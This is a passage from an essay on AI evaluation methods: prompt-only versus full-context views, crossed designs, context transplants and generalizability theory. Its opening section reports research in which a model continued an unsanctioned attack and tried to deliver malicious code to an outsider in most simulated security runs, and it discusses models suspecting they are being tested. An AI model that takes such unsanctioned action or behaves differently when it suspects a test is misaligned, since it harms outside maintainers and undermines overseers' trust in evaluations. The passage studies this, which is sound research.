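The way Mythos 5's answers changed during the attack is more persuasive. As it continued, it said more often that the maintainer was simulated. Yet when Claude Opus 5 assessed the tool results from 25 runs, it found evidence against a link between the maintainer and the exercise in 18, no evidence in six and evidence for a link in one. Mythos 5's own actions seem to have changed its stated view more than anything it learned. The reason for this is less certain. The researchers suspect that training rewarded finishing tasks, but they didn't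 have enough information about the training to check.

Another possibility is that the model continued the attack because the summary described it as already in progress. Even after the edits, the summary's list of next steps included ways to continue. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned action in about a fifth of the original runs, but it almost always continued the attack when it started from this summary. The two rates aren't directly comparable, because the researchers chose a run in which the attack had already begun. The difference still suggests that the model's earlier work, now part of its context, mattered more than the added facts about the maintainer.

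The other models' results also fit this reading. Järviniemi and colleagues also tested eight models in 100 simulated security exercises that opened with a summary of failed attempts to solve the task. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, but Opus 5 did so in 1%, Mythos 5.1 in 0.3% and GPT-5.5 in none. These last three models had often continued the attack in the replay, where the summary presented Mythos 5's plan as their own. Part of the contrast comes from the scoring, since the replay also counted preparing for the attack as continuing it.

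History and motivated reasoning can both contribute, but the models still differ, since Opus 5.5 received the same plan and did not follow it. Researchers could estimate how much the plan contributed by deleting it from the summary while keeping the facts about the maintainer, or by inserting it into runs that had gone well.

Mythos 5 questioned in only 9% of the replays whether its tool results were simulated, so doubt that the replay was real is unlikely to explain its persistence. Suspicion of a test makes the good behaviour of later models harder to interpret. In the 100 exercises, Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in 2% of runs, and the newer Claude models raised it much more often. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes a disagreement between Anthropic and AISI over whether better training or greater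 awareness explains the improvement, but AISI's own paper concludes that its data cannot separate the two.

GPT-6 Astra was even harder to interpret because it stated in 89% of the exercises that its tool results were fabricated. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore left it out of their main analysis of the replay. But they recommend treating misbehaviour as important evidence even when a model says it is in a simulation, because models sometimes say this in real use too. OpenAI found such statements in 0.76% of its internal traffic, and Mythos 5 mistook a real maintainer for part of a simulation.

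## Evaluation designs that could tell the two views apart

Most of the experiments so far tested whether one piece of context matters, such as a label, a memory profile or a note about monitoring. To choose between the prompt-only and full-context views, an evaluator needs to know how much a behaviour varies across the contexts in which a model is used, and whether that variation would change the conclusion. Measuring this requires many contexts and several models, but the design is fairly simple, and the analysis uses methods that educational researchers developed decades ago.

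### What each view predicts

| Claim | Prediction | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Context makes no important difference (prompt-only) | Each model's rate stays within a small margin across contexts | Larger differences that recur in new runs and wordings |
| Context effects average out (weaker prompt-only) | The usual test gives about the same rate as the average over real use | A usual test whose rate is well above or below that average |
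| Context shifts all models alike (prompt-only for comparisons) | The gaps between models stay about the same | Gaps that widen, close or reverse between contexts |
| Context shifts behaviour systematically (full-context) | Patterns found in some contexts also appear in new ones | Differences too small to matter across the sampled contexts |

The weaker prompt-only claim is easy to confirm by mistake. The average result over enough randomly drawn contexts will be stable however strongly context affects outputs, so a stable average is no evidence for the claim. Testing the claim requires comparing that average with the result of the usual test, often a request in a nearly empty context window. In the writing-task experiment, the two were not close, because the bare question gave results near one end of the range.

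Finding no significant difference is not enough to support the prompt-only view either, because the test may have been too small to detect one. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) tests whether further training has changed a model and, when it finds no significant change, also reports how large a change the test could have missed.

The same approach works for context. Suppose an evaluator decides in advance that differences under 3 percentage points are too small to matter. A 95% confidence interval from −1 to +2 points would then support the prompt-only view for that comparison, and one from +5 to +11 would support the full-context view. An interval from −6 to +8 would support neither.

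### A crossed design

In a crossed design, every model answers every request in every context. For example, six models might answer 50 requests in 20 contexts, with two wordings of each request and two runs of each wording, for a total of 6 × 50 × 20 × 2 × 2 = 24,000 replies. Because all the models are tested in the same contexts, a context that makes every model refuse more often does not favour any of them. The analysis can use the logistic model from the workplace experiment, with terms added for each combination of language model and context.

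The 20 contexts should be a random sample of the use that the evaluator wants to predict. The design also needs several controls:

| Control | Mistake it helps to prevent |
|---|---|
| A neutral context | Misjudging which of two contexts moved the rate |
| Irrelevant filler of equal length | Attributing an effect of length to content |
| Paraphrases of the request and the context | Mistaking a reaction to one phrase for a reaction to the situation |
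| Contexts held back for a final test | Finding patterns that exist only in the contexts already analysed |
| A check that the correct answer has not changed | Counting a sensible adjustment as a fault |
| Hypotheses fixed in advance | Choosing the most striking of many possible results |

A neutral context should differ as little as possible from the others. Burnat and Davidson kept the sender and surrounding wording the same in all three framings and changed only the clause that set the framing. They removed this clause before the grader saw the reply, so the grader could not react to it.

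Even so, a prompt meant to be neutral can affect the output. Trhlik and colleagues found that models given only the question reasoned in a formal, essay-like style and hedged more than in any of the writing tasks. The neutral result is a useful reference point, but there is no reason to treat it as the model's true behaviour.

Paraphrasing the context tests whether an effect depends on the experimenter's wording. Trhlik and colleagues reworded the lines that introduced their writing tasks and repeated the country experiment on Llama-3.3-70B. Of the 60 comparisons between writing tasks, 31 were significant, up from 22, so the effect of the writing task was not limited to the original wording.

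*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) requires all paraphrases to keep the same task or grading rubric, inserted content, answer format, reasoning level and scoring method. Someone should check this before the replies come in, because a checker who has seen the results may be tempted to reject paraphrases that gave inconvenient ones.

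Checking that context leaves the correct answer unchanged is easiest when software can compute that answer. In *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026), a solver computes the answer independently of the context the model receives. For advice or moral questions, people can read each request with its context and decide whether the context ought to affect the answer. They should do this without seeing the replies.

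Repeated runs can measure variation only if each reply is newly generated. In *Ask Which, Not How Good*, Anand (2026) asked language models to grade the same answers several times and at first got identical results in 99.8% of cases, because the service relaying the requests was returning stored replies. An evaluator who missed this would have concluded that reruns almost never vary and treated every small difference between contexts as real. Kaplan's null test helps catch the opposite problem by comparing two separate samples from the same unchanged model. A clear difference between them means something is wrong with the measurement.

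Evaluators should also ask each question in a fresh context window. They sometimes save money by asking many questions in one conversation, but then each question becomes context for the next. In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, Marks and Vollberg (2026) asked models to rate how winning or losing various sums would feel. When two models rated each sum in a separate window, the ratings rose with roughly the 0.18th power of the amount, so a £10 gain scored about 1.5 times as high as a £1 gain. When the models could see their own earlier ratings, the power was around 0.45 and the factor about 2.8. When they rated all the sums together, the power was above 0.85 and the factor at least 7. Rating the sums together also changed the request, but showing the models their earlier ratings mainly added their own answers to the context.

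The number of requests needed depends on the size of the effect the evaluator wants to detect. Burnat and Davidson planned a full study with 480 items, which would give an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference. From their pilot, they estimated that they would need 103 items to compare refusals under test and neutral framing, and 884 to compare test with real-use framing. By these estimates, the planned study would be large enough for the first comparison but much too small for the second.

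### Moving one request between real conversations

Invented contexts may leave out whatever matters most in real ones. A context transplant avoids this by placing the same request, word for word, at the end of many real histories. It could work as follows:

1. Choose requests that make sense by themselves and whose correct answer does not depend on the conversation.
2. Draw real conversations at random and cut each one at a point where the user could send a new message.
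3. Add each request to each history, and have every model reply several times.
4. Compare the variation between histories with the variation between runs of the same history.

In deployment simulation, every history keeps its own last message, so requests and histories vary together. If conversations about illness get more cautious replies, the reason could be the earlier messages or that people ask riskier questions at the end. A transplant separates these two explanations by ending every history with the same question, such as how to store leftover rice.

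*Beyond the Final Prompt* (Tannenbaum, 2026) used a similar design but removed histories instead of swapping them. For 180 real conversations, GPT-5.4 mini answered the user's last message with the full history, with no history, and with a summary of up to 160 words. Another model then judged whether the answers differed in a way that could change what the user did. After weighting to match the two sources of conversations, 44.7% of the answers without history differed in this way from those with the full history. With the summary, 30.8% still differed, although users' requests were satisfied about equally well.

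Each condition had only one run, so some of these answers would probably have differed even with identical input. Because both percentages include this variation, the 13.9-point gap between them is better evidence of a real effect than either figure alone.

Evaluators also shouldn't count the whole 44.7% as a fault, because many last messages are like "Which one would you choose?", which nobody could answer well without the history. *RealCompanion* (2026) similarly notes that when added context improves a long-memory chatbot's average answer, the improvement combines the effects on messages that need the context and messages that don't. Evaluators should sort messages into these two groups first. Those that don't need the context are suitable for transplants, and there may be many of them, since most of what people write to a companion chatbot is about the present.

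Some requests recur naturally across conversations. *Old Habits Die Hard* (2026) examines questions that appeared more than once in a set of 100 conversations with a Llama 3.1 model, and reports that some got a different kind of answer in different conversations. To interpret a count of such questions, evaluators also need to rerun the same conversations and measure how often the kind of answer changes by chance.

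A transplanted request may look odd in its new conversation, such as a question about rice at the end of a long talk about divorce. The model could respond to the change of subject or take it as a sign of a test. An evaluator can estimate this effect by including some histories on related subjects and by adding a phrase such as "On another topic" to some of the requests. The results still apply only to requests that can stand alone.

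### Generalizability theory

After collecting the replies, the evaluator has to decide how far the results apply beyond the contexts tested. Generalizability theory was made for this kind of problem. Educational researchers use it to find out how much an exam score depends on the student and how much on the particular questions and examiners. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (Song, Lee and Jiao, 2025) describes its two stages. A generalizability study estimates how much each source contributes to the variation in scores, and a decision study uses those estimates to plan a better test.

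For models and contexts, the simplest version treats each score as a sum:

score = overall mean + model + context + model-by-context + residual

After the overall mean, these terms match the earlier breakdown of a refusal rate into a stable level, a shared response to the situation, a response specific to each model, and error. Each term has a variance. If the aim is to rank models, the generalizability coefficient is

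G = V(model) / (V(model) + V(model-by-context)/C + V(residual)/(C × R))

where V stands for variance, C is the number of contexts and R is the number of runs in each. G is read like the intraclass correlation, with values near 1 meaning that the scores mostly reflect lasting differences between models. It leaves out the context term, which moves all the models equally and so cannot change their order. With several requests, the formula also needs terms for how models respond to particular requests.

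Suppose that one run is a pass through a short test, and that the score is the percentage of requests the model refuses. A first study estimates the variances, in squared percentage points, as 4 for the model, 9 for model-by-context and 81 for the residual. The evaluator can afford 100 runs per model. Spending them all in one context gives

G = 4 / (4 + 9 + 81/100) = 4/13.81 = 0.29

and dividing them among 20 contexts, with 5 runs in each, gives

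G = 4 / (4 + 9/20 + 81/100) = 4/5.26 = 0.76

The cost is the same, but the second test is much better at ranking models. The table adds two ways of expressing the difference, assuming that all the terms follow bell curves:

| How the 100 runs are spent | G | Chance of ranking two random models correctly | Gap between two models needed to rule out chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 context, 100 runs | 0.29 | 68% | 8.7 points |
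| 20 contexts, 5 runs each | 0.76 | 84% | 3.1 points |
| 100 contexts, 1 run each | 0.82 | 86% | 2.6 points |

The last column uses a formula from Anand, 1.96 × √(2 × error variance), where the error variance is the sum of all the terms in the denominator of G except V(model). Using 100 contexts with one run each would be slightly better, but the evaluator could not then separate the model-by-context term from variation between runs. The first study therefore needs at least two runs per context.

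More runs in a single context would hardly help. Even with unlimited runs, G could not rise above 4/(4 + 9) = 0.31, because reruns do not reduce the model-by-context term. Anand found the same kind of ceiling in tests where one language model grades the answers of others, because adding questions cannot remove the judge's bias towards particular systems.

The prompt-only view would be good enough for comparing models if the model-by-context variance were small. If it were 0.1 instead of 9, the same calculation would give a G of 0.81 with one context and 0.83 with 20, so testing more contexts would not be worth the effort.

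The context term no longer cancels when the goal is to estimate absolute rates. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026) gives a second coefficient for this case, which adds the variance of such shared shifts to the error. If the context variance in the example were 25, this coefficient would be 0.10 with one context and 0.61 with twenty. A test can therefore rank models fairly well but still give poor estimates of how often each one refuses.

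### The model alone or the model in its setting

The figure of 0.29 would mislead a bank whose assistant always runs with the same system prompt and tools, because the bank only wants to know which model refuses less in that setting. The model's particular response to the setting is then part of what the bank is measuring rather than error, so the coefficient from the same data becomes (4 + 9)/(4 + 9 + 0.81) = 0.94. A claim about one model in one context can be reliable even when a broader claim about the model is not.

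Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, found this contrast in real agent tests. They analysed nearly 30,000 attempts at tasks from nine benchmarks, with 54 models and 13 scaffolds. Coefficients were between 0.935 and 0.994 for ranking particular combinations of model and scaffold, but between 0.148 and 0.841 for ranking the models themselves. Adding unlimited similar tasks would have raised the coefficients for models by at most 0.10. On Online-Mind2Web, which tests website use, the coefficient would have risen only from 0.148 to 0.153.

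Hardy and colleagues also calculated how well the ranking under one scaffold matches the ranking under another. Agreement ranged from 0.151 on Online-Mind2Web to 0.852 on CORE-Bench Hard, which asks agents to reproduce published scientific results. These estimates are rough because most benchmarks had only two scaffolds and none had more than three. The 95% interval for Online-Mind2Web runs from 0.004 to 0.577. A scaffold also does more than add text to the context window, so the figures don't measure the effect of context alone. Still, they are a strong reason not to attribute a leaderboard result to the model alone.

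Combining benchmarks gave better rankings for the same number of tasks, raising the projected coefficient from about 0.44 to 0.75. Hardy and colleagues then checked their estimates of the models' lasting differences against four benchmarks they had left out of the analysis. The estimates agreed better with the rankings on those benchmarks (average rank correlation 0.79) than plain average scores did (0.46). Three of the four comparisons involved only six or seven models, but testing the estimates on new material is the right way to find out whether they generalise. An evaluator could do the same with contexts by analysing 15 of the 20, writing down predictions for the other five, and only then looking at the results.

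### Two models that may have changed places

CORE-Bench Hard also shows how a scaffold can change a comparison. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, from which Hardy and colleagues took most of their data, ran several Claude models with its own scaffold, CORE-Agent. The leaderboard's page *Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025)* gives that model's score as 42.22%, or 19 of the 45 tasks. Its *CORE-Agent* page lists 24 models, apparently from best to worst, with Claude Opus 4.1 first and Opus 4.5 fourth.

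The order was very different with Claude Code as the scaffold. Opus 4.5 scored 77.78% (35 tasks) and Opus 4.1 scored 42.22%, according to the *Claude Code* page. A buyer who had seen only the first results might have chosen the older Opus 4.1, which solved 16 fewer tasks than Opus 4.5 with Claude Code.

With 45 tasks, a lead of three or four could easily be chance, so the earlier order is less certain than the later one. Opus 4.5's rise from 19 to 35 tasks is too large to explain by chance. The leaderboard's *CORE-Bench Hard* page describes the improvement as drastic, especially after its staff corrected some grading errors by hand, and calls the benchmark solved. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* says that Nicholas Carlini, an outside researcher, reported the improvement within about a week of the original results. These changes occurred on the benchmark where rankings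 agreed best between scaffolds, so a high overall coefficient does not guarantee that a particular pair of models will stay in order.

Specialised scaffolds do not always make such a difference. The research organisation METR measures the length of tasks that AI systems can complete. Its *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) found that neither Claude Code nor Codex appeared to beat METR's own simpler scaffolds when running Opus 4.5 and GPT-5. Evaluators have to measure the size of the effect for each kind of task.

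### Which contexts to sample

Nobody can list every possible context, but evaluators can still sample contexts at random if they clearly define the population, such as "English customer-service chats at this bank in March". Without a defined population, G has no definite meaning. In Anand's work, the ceiling for a single judge on one benchmark was 0.600 when the population included a deliberately weak judge, an old one and a duplicate, and 0.798 when it included only six current models. The benchmark looked unusable for ranking systems with the first population and nearly adequate with the second.

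The measured effect of context can depend heavily on which conversations are tested. In Tannenbaum's data, removing the history changed the answer in 68.5% of the commercial conversations but in 35.4% of those from PRISM, a public research collection, so neither figure should be read as the effect of context on chatbots in general.

Even when the population of contexts is clear, evaluations often include too few of them. Kishore illustrates this with invented ratings from three models and four wordings. The estimated variance between models was 0.077, with a 95% interval from 0.020 to 4.136. Three contexts would give an equally imprecise estimate of the variance between contexts. An evaluator who can test only three should report three separate results rather than generalize to other contexts.

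### Rare dangers and implausible scenes

A low average failure rate can hide a rare kind of context in which a model usually fails. Suppose one kind of context makes up 1 in 1,000 conversations, and a model leaks private data in 90% of runs in contexts of that kind and never in others. Its average leak rate is 0.09%. A random sample of 20 contexts has a 98% chance of including none of that kind, and a sample of 1,000 has a 37% chance.

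Trhlik and colleagues found a less extreme case. For six of the seven world regions they tested, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing one death there when it was writing a school essay. It did so for two regions when writing a video script and for none in the other three contexts. Averaging over the five contexts would make this look like a mild general tendency. Evaluators should therefore report the results for each context and look at the worst ones as well as the mean.

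Evaluators still need tests that look for harmful contexts, but they must not include the results in the average unless they know how common those contexts are and weight the results accordingly.

Varying every feature independently can also produce scenes that no user would ever encounter, such as a children's homework helper with a folder of hospital records and a warning about a chip order. The mismatch may lead a model to identify the scene as a test. Evaluators can exclude impossible combinations, or ask people to rate how plausible each scene is before anyone sees the replies.

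Sampling whole contexts from real use avoids such scenes, but then the features are correlated. If hospital conversations are both longer and more serious than others, an evaluator cannot easily tell from a random sample whether length or seriousness made the model cautious. The two methods work best together. An evaluator can use real contexts to estimate how much context matters, then build a factorial experiment around the features that seem most important.

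### Evidence from inside the model

Researchers with access to a model's weights can also check whether two contexts change its internal activations. Outside evaluators usually lack this access, but both views are about behaviour, and the crossed design only requires sending a model text and reading its replies. Internal methods are important for explaining an effect or finding out whether a model recognises a test without saying so.

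Internal readings can also suggest that a behavioural test has missed something. Kaplan trained a small reasoning model, Qwen3.5-9B, on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful. Even when up to three-quarters of the advice was harmful, the model's test answers looked no different from those of a version trained only on good advice, although its internal activations had shifted steadily. When Kaplan switched off the model's reasoning, its answers shifted too. The internal readings gave the first hint, but the decisive check was switching off reasoning, which many outside evaluators can do themselves.

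Results can be consistent across contexts and still be wrong. In *Knowledge without Wisdom*, Hardy and Kim (2026) had 16 models rate transcripts of school lessons. The models agreed with one another more than with expert observers, and the choice of model and prompt reliably explained only 15% of the error in predicting how much pupils learned. Much of the error was common to all the models, so adding more models would not have revealed it. A crossed design likewise needs an outside standard, such as human judgements or records of what happened in real use.

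### What to state about the context

Readers often cannot tell how an evaluator ran a test. Anand examined 628 papers that used language models as judges and found that fewer than one in four stated whether the evaluation had been run more than once. A useful report on a model's behaviour would state at least:

- the full text around the request, including the system prompt, tool definitions, date and earlier messages, and their order
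- the population of contexts, how the evaluator sampled from it, and what the sample left out
- the exact model version, the route used to reach it, the dates of the tests, and the temperature and reasoning settings
- any memory, retrieval, caching, shortening or summarising that could change what the model receives
- the number of requests, contexts, wordings and runs
- the result in each context, along with the noise floor and the uncertainty of the average
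- whether the conclusion is about the model in general or about the model in one setting

The first item is difficult when the conversations are private. Tannenbaum published scores and general features for each case but kept the text confidential, so readers can check the statistics but can't repeat the experiment. An evaluator in the same position could add a smaller set of invented or public conversations that anyone can run. *Silent Cost* makes its contexts reproducible by switching off memory and retrieval on the server and putting the whole context into each request.

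Like Kaplan's result, a finding by Trhlik and colleagues supports including the reasoning setting on the list. When they had one Qwen3 model answer without reasoning first, the typical shift in how it traded one outcome against another fell from more than twofold to 1.36-fold. A reader who did not know the setting could easily misjudge the size of context's effect.

The wording of the main claim should match the sample. "The model refuses 35% of these requests" suggests that the rate is a fixed property of the model. A longer version would be "In 20 contexts drawn from a bank's customer chats in March, the model refused 35% of these requests on average, and between 20% and 60% in individual contexts." From this version, a hospital can see that the test did not cover its own use, and the bank can see how far its next conversation might differ from the average.
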